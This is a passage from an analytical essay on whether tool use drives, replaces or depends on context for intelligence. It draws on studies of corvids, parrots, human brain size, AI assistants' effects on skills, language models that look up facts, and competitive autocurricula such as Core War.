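Corvids, the family of crows, ravens and jays, offer a way to compare these explanations. The lines leading to birds and mammals separated about 280 million years ago, by the estimate that Seed and colleagues use. A mammal's neocortex has layers, while the corresponding parts of a bird's brain consist of clusters of cells. If corvids and apes think alike, they probably evolved the ability independently, much as birds and bats evolved wings. Pressures that both groups faced are then more likely to be the cause than pressures that only one faced.

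| Pressure | Chimpanzees | Corvids |
|---|---|---|
| Scattered food | Fruit and leaves | Crops and insects; many species also hide food and must find it again |
| Varied diet | 328 recorded foods | More than 170 species of plants and animals in rooks |
| Hidden food | Nuts, nest-building insects | Seeds and insects in the ground |
| Alliances | With several others, and tactical | Usually with one or two others |
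| Routine toolmaking | Extensive | New Caledonian crows only |

The two groups are most alike in the first three rows. Most corvids keep the same mate for years, so they have less need than chimpanzees to follow shifting alliances. Most also don't use tools. Seed and colleagues conclude that the theories based on varied diets and hidden food predict complex thinking in corvids better than theories based on tools.

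Western scrub-jays don't routinely make tools, yet they remember what food they hid and when, and recover perishable items while these are still edible. They also keep track of which competitor saw them hide it. When experimenters replaced a jay that had watched the hiding with one that had watched a different hiding, the bird that had hidden the food treated the newcomer as if it didn't know where the food was. Chimpanzees make a similar distinction between informed and uninformed rivals. The scrub-jays' abilities show that routine toolmaking isn't necessary for this level of intelligence.

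This doesn't show that tools had no effect in apes, since different pressures can lead to similar results. Seed and colleagues also warn that the evidence is largely correlations with brain size, which don't show whether animals evolved large brains because they had to dig for food, or dig for food because some other pressure gave them large brains. Corvids may also have little use for tools because a beak already digs and hammers well.

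### An urge to combine objects

Intelligence alone doesn't explain which species use tools. Trainers have taught Japanese macaques, marmosets and degus (small South American rodents) to use them, sometimes over thousands of trials, yet nobody has found these species using tools habitually in the wild. Colbourne and Auersperg propose that these animals lack the motivation to combine objects for its own sake.

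They hypothesize that the more often an animal combines objects without outside reward, the more likely it is to discover tool use. A bird that enjoys poking sticks into holes will eventually poke one into a hole with a grub in it. Combining objects also trains the necessary movements and teaches the animal how objects affect one another. The hypothesis covers only tools used on outside objects. It excludes scratching oneself with a stick, which is simpler because the animal has to manage the relation between an object and its own body rather than between two outside objects.

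The most direct evidence comes from two studies that Auersperg and colleagues ran on nine species of parrot and three of corvid. They gave groups of birds cubes, balls, rings and sticks, and boards fitted with tubes, holes and poles, with no food reward for using them. Species known to be capable of tool use combined loose objects at high rates and fitted them to the boards. Only Goffin's cockatoos and young New Caledonian crows, the most accomplished tool users in the studies, combined three loose objects at once. The cockatoos' result is especially useful because they were tested before tool use appeared in that captive group, so their play can't have been a side effect of using tools.

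Observations of development also fit the idea that combining objects leads to tool use. Young chimpanzees, orangutans, capuchins, baboons, long-tailed macaques and New Caledonian crows combine objects before they use tools. Children aged 15 to 24 months combined objects about equally at all ages, but the older ones were better with tools. Children who combined objects more were also better at problems that require a means to an end. However, simple actions usually come before complicated ones anyway, so combining objects first may not be what leads to tool use.

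Ecology shapes how an animal combines objects, and therefore what kind of tool use it develops. New Caledonian crows, whose ancestors probably hid food in crevices, mostly inserted objects and never stacked rings on poles. Goffin's cockatoos, which eat many kinds of hidden food, did both. Long-tailed macaques pound food to open it. On Bali, those that often struck stones together or against surfaces in play were more likely to discover how to open a puzzle box by pounding it with a stone.

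Colbourne and Auersperg place flexible and stereotyped tool use on one spectrum. A species with a narrow urge, such as the digger wasp's urge to place stones on its burrow, tends to develop one form of tool use. If that form improves survival, natural selection may make it innate. A forager that tries many combinations can discover many kinds of tool. Woodpecker finches inherit a disposition to use sticks, yet in one experiment five young finches developed an upward levering technique that would have been useless in the wild.

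The hypothesis also predicts that tool use will appear more often where animals have time to play, as in captivity or on islands with few predators, and that it will first emerge at the age when a species combines objects most. Most of the evidence so far is correlational. There is also some risk of circularity, because using a tool on an object is itself a way of combining objects. Studies that record unrewarded play before testing tool use largely avoid this problem, but few exist.

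### What tool use reveals about intelligence

If this hypothesis is right, we can infer little about an animal's intelligence from its lack of tools. Wild bonobos seldom use tools to get food, and they handle objects less than chimpanzees do. But captive bonobos use tools as diverse and complex as those of chimpanzees, and experiments that compare the great apes directly have found few differences between species. Rooks also use tools in captivity, although nobody has recorded them doing so in the wild.

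The presence of tool use is also an uncertain guide to intelligence. Colbourne and Auersperg call cognition a "mediating factor", meaning that it affects how varied and skilled tool use becomes more than whether tool use starts. They still expect brain size and tool use to be correlated, because foragers that try many combinations must manage complicated relations between objects. Such a correlation would not show that intelligence alone produced tool use, let alone that tool use produced intelligence.

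Social rivalry or a difficult diet may make an animal intelligent, but it may never pick up a tool unless it is also interested in combining objects. Tool use would then be a by-product of both intelligence and curiosity, rather than of intelligence alone.

### Bodies that changed after tool use began

Selection can still act on a by-product if it becomes important enough. New Caledonian crows, woodpecker finches and the Hawaiian ʻalalā, a crow now extinct in the wild, are island birds whose ancestors probably had fewer predators and fewer competitors for insects in wood. All three develop basic stick use without an adult to copy. In New Caledonia's dry forest, beetle larvae that crows extract with tools supply a substantial share of the fat in their diet, so handling tools better could bring an advantage.

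*Adaptive bill morphology for enhanced tool manipulation in New Caledonian crows* (Matsui, Hunt and colleagues, 2016) compared the bills of ten crow species and a woodpecker. Only the New Caledonian crow had a short, deep bill with a straight upper cutting edge and an upturned lower tip, which together grip a tool much as a thumb and forefinger do. A straight bill also lets the bird hold a stick firmly with the far end close to its line of sight. Large-billed crows, which have curved bills, were trained to use tools but had to hold them crossways and sweep food towards themselves.

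These features might instead have evolved for digging in wood, which New Caledonian crows also do. But Matsui and colleagues note that woodpeckers that dig in hard wood have slender bills and strike with them closed, while other birds that specialize in opening wood tend to have curved bills. They consider it highly probable that at least some features of the crow's bill evolved after tool use began. Woodpecker finches use tools with curved bills, so a straight bill improves tool use but isn't necessary for it.

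The crow's eyes may be a second adaptation. Troscianko, von Bayern and colleagues (2012), in *Extreme binocular vision and a straight bill facilitate tool use*, found an unusually large overlap between the fields of the two eyes. *Why clever crow is no bird brain* (2012), a news report on the study, puts the overlap at 61.5 degrees, at least 23.9 degrees more than in the other crows examined, none of which use tools. The wide overlap may help the crow see the tip of its tool with one eye, rather than judge depth with both. According to *Avian binocular vision*, a 2017 study of what birds can see around their beaks, a crow probing a narrow hole holds the stick at an angle, and only the eye on the opposite side can see the tip. The study also describes the binocular field of American crows as particularly wide, so part of the trait may be older than habitual tool use.

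The bill is the stronger evidence that tool use can change the animals that depend on it, though a better grip doesn't require more intelligence.

### When a by-product becomes a driver

Defenders of the view that tools drove intelligence can accept that something else made the first tool users clever. Seed and colleagues themselves allow that tool use may express an existing intelligence and that its routine use may then select for more. The earlier model of payoffs can show how this would work. Let *b* again be unaided ability, and let *m* measure how much the environment rewards it:

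payoff = 2*m*√*b* − *b*

Selection moves ability to *b* = *m*², so if *m* is 2, ability settles at 4. Suppose that an animal needs an ability of 9 to use a tool that would raise *m* by 1. Using the tool would increase the payoff from 4 to 9. But selection works by small steps, and each step in ability above 4 reduces the payoff until the tool becomes usable, so ability stays at 4.

Now suppose that social rivalry raises *m* to 3. Ability rises to 9 and the animals begin to use the tool, which raises *m* to 4 and ability to 16. Rivalry started the growth, but the tool added more, 7 units compared with 5. With other numbers, the tool might add almost nothing. The reply therefore describes a real possibility, but it doesn't show that tools contributed much in any actual species.

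When Biro and colleagues reviewed the direct evidence in 2013, they knew of only one attempt to measure the effect of tool use on reproduction. In that study, bottlenose dolphins in Shark Bay, Australia, that used sponges to protect their snouts while foraging had no more calves than those that never did. Even the researchers running long-term studies of chimpanzees had published nothing on whether better tool users leave more offspring.

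Comparing tool users with their close relatives would help show whether tool use drove the growth of intelligence or resulted from it. If tool use drove it, only the tool users should do unusually well on tasks without tools. If intelligence came first, relatives whose ancestors branched off before tool use began should also do well. If tool use began as a by-product and later became a driver, ability should be high across the family and higher still among the tool users. Teschke, Wascher and colleagues (2013) made comparisons of this kind in *Did tool-use evolve with enhanced physical cognitive abilities?* and found that tool users outperformed their relatives among crows but not among finches.

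The urge to combine objects needs the same comparison. Young ravens and New Caledonian crows start out combining objects in similar ways, but ravens turn to hiding food while the crows keep combining objects at high rates. Colbourne and Auersperg concede that in these crows tool use may have come first and strengthened the urge.

A dated series of fossil skulls from New Caledonia could show whether the crow's braincase grew before or after its bill changed shape, because the bill's straight cutting edge closely follows the bone beneath. If the braincase grew first, that would favour the by-product view, although the bill might have begun to change long after the crows first used tools.

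Researchers could also look for selection in a living population where only some animals use tools. They would measure each animal's ability on tasks that don't involve tools and count its surviving offspring. If tools now select for intelligence, greater ability should increase the number of surviving offspring more among tool users than among the others. The dolphin records can't settle this, because they show equal average numbers of calves, not whether cleverer sponge users have more calves than other sponge users.

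## The view that outside resources replace inner ability

On this view, outside resources mainly substitute for unaided ability. Selection can remove abilities as well as add them. Humphrey assumed that animals lose abilities they don't need, and a good tool might make some abilities unnecessary. An animal that can follow its own tracks home needs less memory for the route, so the brain tissue behind that memory may no longer be worth the energy it uses.

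### Minds that include notebooks

The philosophers Clark and Chalmers argue in *The Extended Mind* (1998) that some thinking takes place partly outside the head. One of their examples is Tetris, a video game in which players fit falling shapes into gaps. David Kirsh and Paul Maglio calculated that turning a shape by 90 degrees with a button takes about 300 milliseconds, including the time to select the button, while imagining the same turn takes about 1,000. Players often press the button just to find out whether a shape will fit. Clark and Chalmers argue that if we would call this process thinking when it happens in the head, we should also call it thinking when part of it happens on a screen.

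Clark and Chalmers extend the argument to beliefs with an imagined man called Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes everything he learns in a notebook. To visit a museum, he looks up the address and walks to 53rd Street. A woman called Inga makes the same trip from memory. They conclude that Otto believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before he looked, because the notebook does for him what memory does for Inga. He always has it with him, he can consult it easily, and he trusts what he reads there.

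Otto's notebook restores his assisted ability to roughly Inga's level, but it doesn't improve the poor memory that makes him need it. Clark and Chalmers accept that removing the outside part of an extended mind lowers its competence, just as removing part of the brain would. They also discuss an objection based on what they call the Naked Mind, the set of mental resources a person can use anywhere. They reply that a reliable notebook can belong to a mind too, but agree that this portable set is "of interest in its own right". A transfer test without tools measures this set. Whether the notebook is part of Otto's mind is a separate question from whether dependence on notebooks would select for better or worse memories.

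Clark and Chalmers suggest that evolution has favoured abilities "especially geared to parasitizing the local environment", partly to reduce the load on memory. They compare this to the way fish swim more efficiently by using swirls in the water, including those they make with their own tails. A fish that swims this way can presumably manage with less muscle, but it has to time its movements well. An outside resource may likewise reduce the need for one ability while increasing the need for another. Clark and Chalmers also speculate that language, by letting people think with outside symbols, contributed as much to humanity's recent intellectual growth as any improvement inside the head.

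### Marks that take the place of memory

Martin, Mince and colleagues (2026), in *Artifacts as Memory Beyond the Agent Boundary*, express part of this idea mathematically. They define an artifact as an observation that guarantees the agent made a different observation earlier. Their example is a reader called Alice, who folds the corner of a page when she stops reading and unfolds it when she resumes. In her world a page is never folded until she has seen it unfolded, so a folded page guarantees that she saw an unfolded one earlier, even if she doesn't remember it.

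Their main result, the Artifact Reduction Theorem, concerns an agent's history *H*, the sequence of everything it has observed and done. If the history contains an artifact, the agent can drop one observation and predict what comes next equally well from the shorter history *H*′:

*I*(*O*<sub>*t*+1</sub>; *H*) = *I*(*O*<sub>*t*+1</sub>; *H*′)

Here *O*<sub>*t*+1</sub> is the next observation, and *I* is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. To prove the theorem, Martin and colleagues remove the observation that the artifact guarantees, which occurred *k* steps earlier, and split the information in the full history into two parts:

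*I*(*O*<sub>*t*+1</sub>; *H*) = *I*(*O*<sub>*t*+1</sub>; *H*′) + *I*(*O*<sub>*t*+1</sub>; *O*<sub>*t*−*k*</sub> | *H*′)

The last term is what the removed observation adds for an agent that already has the rest. It is zero because the agent can infer the removed observation from the artifact, which is still in *H*′. Each further artifact that guarantees a different observation lets the agent drop one more observation.

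The proof works only if the artifact also shows when the earlier observation occurred, which the definition doesn't require. If Alice could have folded the page on either Monday or Tuesday, the fold proves that she once saw the page unfolded, but she can't tell from it which day's observation she can safely forget. The theorem therefore covers fewer marks than the definition does. It also concerns what an agent would need to store, and doesn't show whether a learning agent would actually manage with less memory.

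Martin and colleagues tested that with programs that learned to find a hidden goal on a grid of 13 by 13 cells. Each cell had its own faint pattern of black dots, and in some versions the grid contained a visible path or a set of geometric landmarks. The programs could see at most the nine cells around them, but not walls, the goal or their own position. They earned one point for reaching the goal, then started again. They earned nothing for following a path.

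The simplest program was a linear learner. It estimated the future reward from each of the four possible moves by multiplying every pixel in its view by a weight learned for that move and adding up the results. Martin and colleagues varied its capacity from 16 to 576 weights per move. The table gives the average total reward over 30 runs.

| What the learner could see | 16 weights | 64 | 256 | 400 | 576 |
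|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No path | 184 | 1,921 | 6,842 | 6,434 | 7,784 |
| Shortest path to the goal | 6,467 | 6,969 | 9,697 | 9,272 | 9,514 |
| Path eight steps longer | 553 | 2,655 | 8,896 | 8,874 | 9,258 |
| Misleading path | 335 | 3,134 | 7,346 | 9,143 | 9,553 |
| Random path | 146 | 3,900 | 8,292 | 8,102 | 9,005 |
| Landmarks | 193 | 2,368 | 7,657 | 7,475 | 8,509 |
| The learner's own fading trail | 250 | 2,029 | 7,599 | 7,639 | 8,085 |

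A learner with 16 weights per move that could see the shortest path earned more than three times as much reward as one with 64 weights and no path, and about as much as one with 400. But learners with fewer weights also had narrower views, down to a square of 4 by 4 pixels, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of memory from that of field of view.

None of the other marks helped the smallest learner much, but larger learners benefited, even from a random path, which suggests that they weren't simply following it. Distinctive marks probably made places easier to tell apart. By Martin and colleagues' test, landmarks replaced some capacity, because a learner with 256 weights and landmarks beat one with 400 weights and no landmarks. But the learner without a path did worse with 400 weights than with 256, and with 576 it slightly outscored the 256-weight learner that had landmarks.

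Deep networks gained less from being shown a path. The smallest two-layer network earned 406 without a path and 414 with the shortest path. With a path, larger networks sometimes matched or beat even larger ones without one, but a misleading path never gave them a significant advantage of this kind.

The shortest path is more like a signpost than a memory, since someone who already knew the route must have drawn it. The fading trail is closer to Otto's notebook because the learner makes it by moving. It was also among the least helpful marks and passed the statistical test only at a capacity of 256 weights.

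The table also suggests how selection would act if extra weights reduced fitness. Without a path, going from 16 weights to 576 raised the reward by 7,600. With the shortest path it added only 3,047, so selection would favor the extra weights less strongly. But the same increase added 9,218 with a misleading path, and more than 7,600 with a random path or landmarks. Over this range, only the shortest path, which showed the whole solution, was a substitute for capacity, while the cruder marks were complements because learners needed more capacity to use them well. Martin and colleagues set each learner's capacity in advance, so nobody has yet observed selection reducing it in this setting.

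### Facts that a model can look up

For language models, the most obvious ability to replace is memory for facts. Houliston, Odonnat and colleagues (2025) compared models that memorise facts in their weights, the numbers that training adjusts, with models that learn to query a database. Their paper, *Provable Benefits of In-Tool Learning for Large Language Models*, is listed for the 2026 machine-learning conference ICLR under a blunter title, *Tool use is provably more scalable than in-weight memory*.

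The limit on memorising follows from counting. A model with *P* weights of *b* bits each can be in at most 2<sup>*bP*</sup> different states, and it needs a different state for every set of facts it might have to learn. Suppose the facts concern *N* people, and that attribute *a*, such as birthplace, can take *V*<sub>*a*</sub> values. Multiplying the possibilities and taking logarithms gives

*P* ≥ (*N*/*b*) × Σ log₂ *V*<sub>*a*</sub>

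where the sum runs over the attributes. In the experiments each person had one of 7 birthplaces, 16,800 birth dates, 213 addresses and 100 occupations, which comes to about 31 bits. Houliston and colleagues cite an estimate that language models in practice store about 2 bits per weight. At that rate, a model needs roughly 15,600 weights for every thousand people. Facts that follow a pattern take less room, and in the experiments models needed fewer weights when members of a family shared a birthplace, address and occupation.

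A model that looks facts up avoids this limit. Houliston and colleagues describe a network of at most eight processing blocks that can answer questions about any such database. It recognises which attribute the question is about, writes a query, copies the person's name into it and copies the database's reply into the answer. The network has to be larger for more attributes, but not for more people. The proof shows that such a network exists but doesn't show that training will find it.

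They therefore trained small models from scratch, with between 2,000 and 600,000 weights. Models that memorised needed about 8 more weights for each extra fact, roughly double the estimate above. Models with a database also needed more weights at first. When the training set was small, they memorised its facts even though they could look them up, and they failed on databases about other people. Beyond about 1,000 facts, they learned a general procedure for making a query. This procedure worked on new databases, and the models no longer needed more weights as the number of facts grew.

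Houliston and colleagues also taught between 500 and 50,000 invented facts to existing models with up to 8 billion weights. Memorising the facts lowered the models' scores on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible continuation of a passage, especially in the smaller models. Learning to look the facts up in the database left the scores almost unchanged. Models that use the database answer more slowly and can't recall the new facts without it, but replacing memorisation with lookup can protect their other abilities.

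How much inner memory an outside resource can replace depends partly on how much the resource can hold. *When Does Tool Use Increase the Expressive Power of Finite-Precision Recurrent Models?* (Zubić, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies models that process a sequence step by step with a fixed amount of internal memory. It proves that such a model can do without any tool that has a limited number of states if it is given a little more internal memory. Replacing a tool with 1,024 states, for example, takes ten extra bits plus a fixed allowance. An unlimited tape that the model can read and write can save more memory as the input grows. To check whether two strings of *n* bits match, a model without tools has to remember the first string while reading the second, which takes 2<sup>*n*</sup> states, or *n* bits of memory. With the tape, one small controller can do it for strings of any length. These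 results describe what is possible in principle, but learning to use the tape well may be much harder.

### Did human brains shrink?

If outside resources replace inner ability in people, brains might have become smaller as societies stored more knowledge. DeSilva, Traniello and colleagues argued in *When and Why Did Human Brains Decrease in Size?* (2021) that this had happened. They gathered published measurements of 985 skulls from the past ten million years and looked for dates when the trend in brain volume changed. Growth sped up about 2.1 million years ago and slowed about 1.5 million years ago. They estimated that brains began to shrink about 3,000 years ago, some 50 times faster than they had grown. At that rate, brains would have shrunk by about 11% over 3,000 years, although the margin of error is wide.

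DeSilva and colleagues considered other explanations. Human bodies had also become smaller, but this began tens of thousands of years earlier and would account for less than a fifth of the loss. Some researchers think humans domesticated themselves by removing aggressive individuals, and domesticated animals do have smaller brains, but the proposed dates are also far too early. DeSilva and colleagues suggested instead that people had come to rely on shared knowledge and group decisions, so each person could manage with a smaller brain. They proposed studying ants, whose colonies solve problems collectively, to learn how social life affects brain size.

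Villmoare and Grabowski (2022), in *Did the transition to complex societies in the Holocene drive a reduction*, disputed that the shrinkage had happened. They noted that 578 of the skulls, more than half, came from the last 100 years, and only 23 from the critical period between 5,000 and 1,000 years ago. The recent group included 165 skulls from Australian hunter-gatherers, who had not gone through the change to farming and complex society that supposedly caused the decrease. The group's average volume was 1,297 cubic centimetres, below other published averages for living people, which range from about 1,340 to 1,460.

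Villmoare and Grabowski then analysed only modern humans and averaged the skulls from each century, so that the last century no longer dominated the data. They found no significant change around 3,000 years ago, whether they looked at the past 300,000 years or the past 30,000. Even in the full set of skulls, a test that DeSilva and colleagues had not reported showed no significant change at that date. Villmoare and Grabowski concluded that human brain size has been remarkably stable for 300,000 years.

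Their criticism of the date is convincing, but their claim that brain size stayed stable is less convincing. Averaging by century gives a single ancient skull as much weight as hundreds of recent ones and leaves few data points, so the analysis could easily miss a modest decrease. Earlier researchers, using other collections, had also found a decrease. *Neuro-hormonal Regulation Is a Better Indicator of Human Cognitive Abilities* puts it at 100–150 millilitres over the past 10,000 years. In *Human brains have shrunk* (2023), DeSilva, Fannin and colleagues maintained that only the timing and cause were in doubt. The dispute continues, and *Why did the human brain size evolve?* (2025) still treats the decrease as real.

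Even a confirmed decrease in brain size would only weakly support the view that outside resources replaced ability. Among living people, brain size predicts ability only loosely, and smaller bodies or poorer diets could have contributed to the decrease. DeSilva and colleagues rejected other explanations largely because the proposed causes came too early to explain it. If brains instead shrank gradually over 10,000 years, the spread of farming becomes a plausible cause again. A better test would check whether brain size fell in separate populations after each adopted writing or a complex social organisation.

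### Skills that lapse within a lifetime

Studies of living people can show whether relying on a tool weakens a person's own skill, though they concern learning within a lifetime, not selection. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) reviews this evidence and finds it mixed. Two analyses, covering 79 and 54 classroom studies, found that using calculators improved students' calculation and problem-solving. But habitual users of satellite navigation had poorer spatial memory and lost more of it over three years.

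Evidence on AI assistants is newer and weaker. In an experiment with 54 people, 83% of those who wrote an essay with a language model could not accurately quote from their essay just afterwards. This may show only that they had paid less attention to the text, and critics have published objections to the study's analysis. In another study, experienced doctors found growths in 28.4% of colonoscopies before they began using AI to look for them, and in 22.4% of the colonoscopies they later did without AI. But the patients in the two periods differed, only 19 doctors took part, and the number of growths found per procedure did not fall significantly.

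Margondai and colleagues also cite an analysis of more than 400,000 older adults in which those who used technology had a lower risk of cognitive impairment. This could mean using technology keeps people mentally active, or that people in better cognitive health are more likely to use it.

Margondai and colleagues suggest that language models might have a different effect from calculators because a calculator leaves the user to decide what to calculate, whereas a language model can also compose the argument. Users practise less when a tool takes over more of a task. But few of these studies followed people for long, and hardly any measured whether participants used the time they saved to learn something else.

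### What happens to the freed capacity

People who think tools raise intelligence can accept much of this evidence and reply that an agent relieved of one task may use the freed capacity for harder ones. A person who writes down a list no longer has to rehearse it and can think about what the items have in common. If harder problems are available and solving them brings a reward, selection might keep the capacity or even increase it. Villmoare argues similarly in Discover's *has there been a decrease in brain size among modern humans* that complex societies demand more thinking, however much knowledge they store, because competition for mates increases and alliances become more complicated.

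Experiments with language models give this reply only limited support. In *Towards Practical Tool Usage for Continually Learning LLMs* (2024), models learned a series of tasks one after another, and those that could call tools learned new tasks more accurately but forgot more of the earlier ones. The paper proposes that tool use helps models make better use of the knowledge in their own weights. But the tools also supplied answers, so the higher scores show that the models did better with tools and may not reflect any change in the models themselves. In the work by Houliston and colleagues, looking facts up preserved general language ability but did not raise it.

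The reply also holds only if there is something harder to do. In Martin and colleagues' grid, the learner that could see the shortest path earned 9,697 with 256 weights and 9,514 with 576. Seeing the path had largely solved the task, so the extra capacity didn't help. A larger learner might still have had an advantage if the goal had moved or if rivals had been racing to reach it first.

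## The view that the result depends on competition, variety and culture

On the fourth view, most tools are like the shortest path in the grid world, which left little use for extra capacity. A tool by itself exerts little selection pressure, and its effect on general ability depends on the world in which agents use it.

In a hypothetical enclosure, a lever releases food whenever an animal presses it. Once an animal can press the lever, greater intelligence gets it no more food. In a second enclosure, the animals combine sticks, stones and string to open boxes of food, while their neighbours keep finding new ways to steal the food or jam the boxes. Both groups depend on tools to eat, but an animal in the second can always gain from a new idea.

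### Easy paths and hard paths

In 2020 the AI researcher Richard Ngo asked how many environments would lead a learning system to general intelligence. The easy paths hypothesis holds that many would, because general agents greatly outperform narrow ones there and a learner can become general through a series of small improvements. Under the hard paths hypothesis, such environments are rare, and most learners get stuck with narrow skills.

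Selection can fail to produce general ability even where it is the best solution. Suppose an animal faces ten kinds of food problem, each worth 3 units of benefit. A separate routine for each kind uses up 1 unit, so an animal with ten routines has a net benefit of 20. A general method that solves all ten uses up 6, for a net benefit of 24. But suppose the general method has six parts, which use up 1 unit each and do nothing until all six are in place. An animal that starts with ten routines loses 1 unit with every part it adds, and is down to 14 by the time the method works. Only then can it drop the routines and rise to 24. Selection favors whatever has the higher net benefit now, so the first part is selected against. If a lever were the only problem, the general method wouldn't even be the best solution, since its net benefit would be −3 and the routine's would be 2.

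Ngo's main argument for hard paths came from the history of AI. Researchers had expected chess, Go and the video game StarCraft to require general intelligence, but the programs that mastered them were good at nothing else. Ngo also imagined giving other animals as many neurons as humans have, without any added weight or energy use, and leaving them to evolve for a hundred million years with their present bodies. He expected most to gain some narrow skills but never to discover scientific laws, because they live alone, can't handle complex tools or have little use for language.

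Some readers replied that AI wasn't held back by a lack of environments, since programs were still failing at existing Atari games. Others pointed to GPT-3, a language model released in 2020, which had picked up a wide range of human concepts just by predicting text. Language models have since become far more general, so this reply is stronger now. But the text they learn from is a product of human culture. One reader pointed out that language is hard to evolve because speaking and listening are each of little use without the other. Ngo revised the essay to say that a machine avoids this problem if it learns from existing language. A path that is easy for a language model may therefore be hard for an animal.

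### What our own evolution can tell us

Humans evolved without anyone designing their environment. Ngo argued that inferring from this that the path can't be very hard introduces anthropic bias, a distortion that arises because only certain outcomes leave anyone to observe them. Any species that evolves general intelligence will find that its environment was good enough to produce it, however unlikely that was.

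*How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) illustrates the point with two hypotheses. The first is that human-level intelligence evolves on most planets with life, and the second is that it evolves on only one in 10<sup>1000</sup> of them. Under either hypothesis, every civilisation that evolves will find that intelligence evolved on its own planet.

Philosophers disagree about how to correct for this. Under the self-sampling assumption, people should reason as if they were a random draw from all observers who exist. The existence of human intelligence then favours neither hypothesis, because all evolved observers find intelligence on their own planet. Under the self-indication assumption, the fact that we exist also favours hypotheses on which there are more observers. That makes it overwhelmingly likely that intelligence evolves easily, but Shulman and Bostrom acknowledge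 that some people will object to drawing so strong a conclusion from so little evidence.

The bias largely doesn't affect evidence from animals outside our ancestry, because we would be here to ask the question whether or not they had become clever. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a wormlike creature that lived at least 560 million years ago, yet octopuses use tools, as do crows and elephants. Shulman and Bostrom treat such cases as evidence that these abilities aren't extremely hard to evolve, at least for animals that already have nervous systems. There is no such evidence for human-level intelligence, because it has appeared only once. But its single appearance is weaker evidence that it is hard to evolve than it seems, since humans now occupy the niche that another species would need.

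Tool use evolved repeatedly and human-level intelligence evolved once, as one would expect if tool use alone selects only weakly for intelligence. But one can't tell from a single case what else was needed. Ngo listed ten candidates, including large groups, cooked meat, long childhoods and dexterous fingers.

### Competition renews the problem

In *Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction* (2019), Leibo, Hughes and colleagues imagine a person playing Go alone, placing black stones on a 19-by-19 grid to surround as much territory as possible. Once the player finds the best solution, which is to line the edge with stones, there is nothing left to learn. Adding a second player with white stones turns this into a game that has occupied people for millennia.

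Leibo and colleagues call the result of such rivalry an autocurriculum, a series of challenges that interacting learners or species create for one another. One animal at the boxes learns to pull food out with a hooked stick, and its neighbour learns to wait and snatch the food. The first animal now gets less food by using the stick, so it becomes worthwhile to hold the lid down with a stone while eating, which used to be a waste of effort. The animal keeps doing whatever gets it the most food, and its neighbour's behaviour changes what that is, so it finds new techniques without ever deciding to explore. They call this "exploration by exploitation".

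Competition can also make a general method easier to reach. A learner that plays against copies of itself always has an opponent of about its own strength, so a small improvement can be enough to win. If each part of the general method won the learner a few more contests, selection would no longer eliminate the first part.

*Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026) compared fixed and changing opponents in Core War, a game in which short programs share a computer's memory and try to make each other crash. A language model wrote and altered the programs, and an evolutionary algorithm kept the best. In the test with fixed opponents, a separate program was evolved against each of 294 programs written by people. The evolved programs collectively beat or tied with 96.3% of those opponents, but a single evolved program beat or tied with only 27.9% on average, because each had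 specialized against its own opponent.

They then ran the process in rounds, with each new program evolving against earlier winners. Over 96 runs, the winners became better at beating human-written programs they had never faced, and one program beat or tied with 84.54% of them. This supports the view, but later rounds started from earlier winners and so built on more search, which may explain part of the gain. The programs also became more general only within Core War, so the experiment did not test transfer outside the game.

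Competition doesn't always produce new strategies. In rock-paper-scissors, players can switch from one move to the next forever without learning anything, and Leibo and colleagues warn that an autocurriculum can cycle in the same way. Kumar and colleagues reduced such cycles by making each new program face up to ten earlier winners instead of only the latest. This resulted in 77% fewer sets of three programs in which A beat B, B beat C and C beat A.

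The contest must also reward intelligence. If the animals at the boxes simply fought over the food, selection might favour larger teeth. Competition can produce tool use, as it did in the simulated hide-and-seek of *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019). But parasites and immune systems also compete endlessly, and Shulman and Bostrom count that as selection for something other than intelligence.

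It is also unclear whether competition was the main cause of human brain growth. *Why did the human brain size evolve?* describes a model that reproduces the brain and body size of modern humans when 60% of the challenges they face come from the environment, 30% call for cooperation and only 10% involve competition between groups. It reproduces Neanderthals, who also had large brains, with no competition between groups. Researchers chose these percentages to make the model fit, so the results show only that these mixes of challenges could have produced such brains.

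### Variety makes narrow tricks fail

In the example of the ten food problems, the best solution depends on how many kinds of problem there are. With *n* kinds, separate routines have a payoff of 2*n* and the general method has a payoff of 3*n* − 6, so the general method is better only when there are more than six kinds. The lever example has only one kind of problem. In the box example, the number of kinds keeps growing because every new combination of objects can create a new problem.

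But variety helps selection find the general method only if a half-finished version solves some of the problems. An animal that grasps only that heavy things hit harder might open three boxes out of ten, and one that also understands leverage might open five. If the first of the method's six parts is useless without the other five, facing a hundred kinds of problem makes the complete method much more advantageous but doesn't create a path to it.

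The problems must also have something in common. If the boxes changed at random every hour, nothing an animal learned from one would help with the next. Shulman and Bostrom note that a very deadly environment also selects for less learning, because animals have less time to benefit from what they learn.

Some evidence from animals fits this view. Muthukrishna, Doebeli and colleagues (2018), in *The Cultural Brain Hypothesis*, cite a comparison of 36 species in which those with broader diets did better on two tests of self-control. In one test, the animal had to go round a transparent barrier to reach food. However, greater intelligence may lead a species to broaden its diet, rather than result from a broader diet.

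### Culture lets good tools accumulate

When an animal has to work out every technique for itself, most of what it knows is lost when it dies. If the young learn from others, each generation can start from the best techniques of the last, and selection may favour brains that are good at this kind of learning. The young can learn a great deal from others about the boxes, but little about a lever.

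The cultural brain hypothesis is that brains grew because they acquire, store and manage useful knowledge, whether the animal discovers it alone or learns it from others. Muthukrishna and colleagues built a simulation on three assumptions: larger brains are more costly, they can hold more knowledge, and knowledge helps animals to survive or reproduce. It has these main quantities:

| Symbol | Meaning | In the simulation |
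|---|---|---|
| *b* | Brain size | Evolves |
| *a* | Useful knowledge, which can't exceed *b* | Learned |
| *s* | Chance of learning from others instead of alone | Evolves |
| *v* | Chance of learning from adults other than the parent | Evolves |
| *l* | Skill at choosing a knowledgeable adult to copy | Evolves |
| *τ* | Share of an adult's knowledge that a learner picks up, on average | Fixed |
| *ζ* | Share of its brain that an animal fills by learning alone, on average | Fixed |
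| *λ* | How much knowledge improves survival | Fixed |
| *φ* | How strongly breeding favours the knowledgeable | Fixed |

Each animal is born with roughly its parent's traits, learns from its parent or alone, and may then learn a second time, alone or from another adult. Some animals move to another group, and each animal then survives to breed or dies. The risk of death is

*d* = (*b*² / 10,000) × *e*<sup>−*λa*/*b*</sup>

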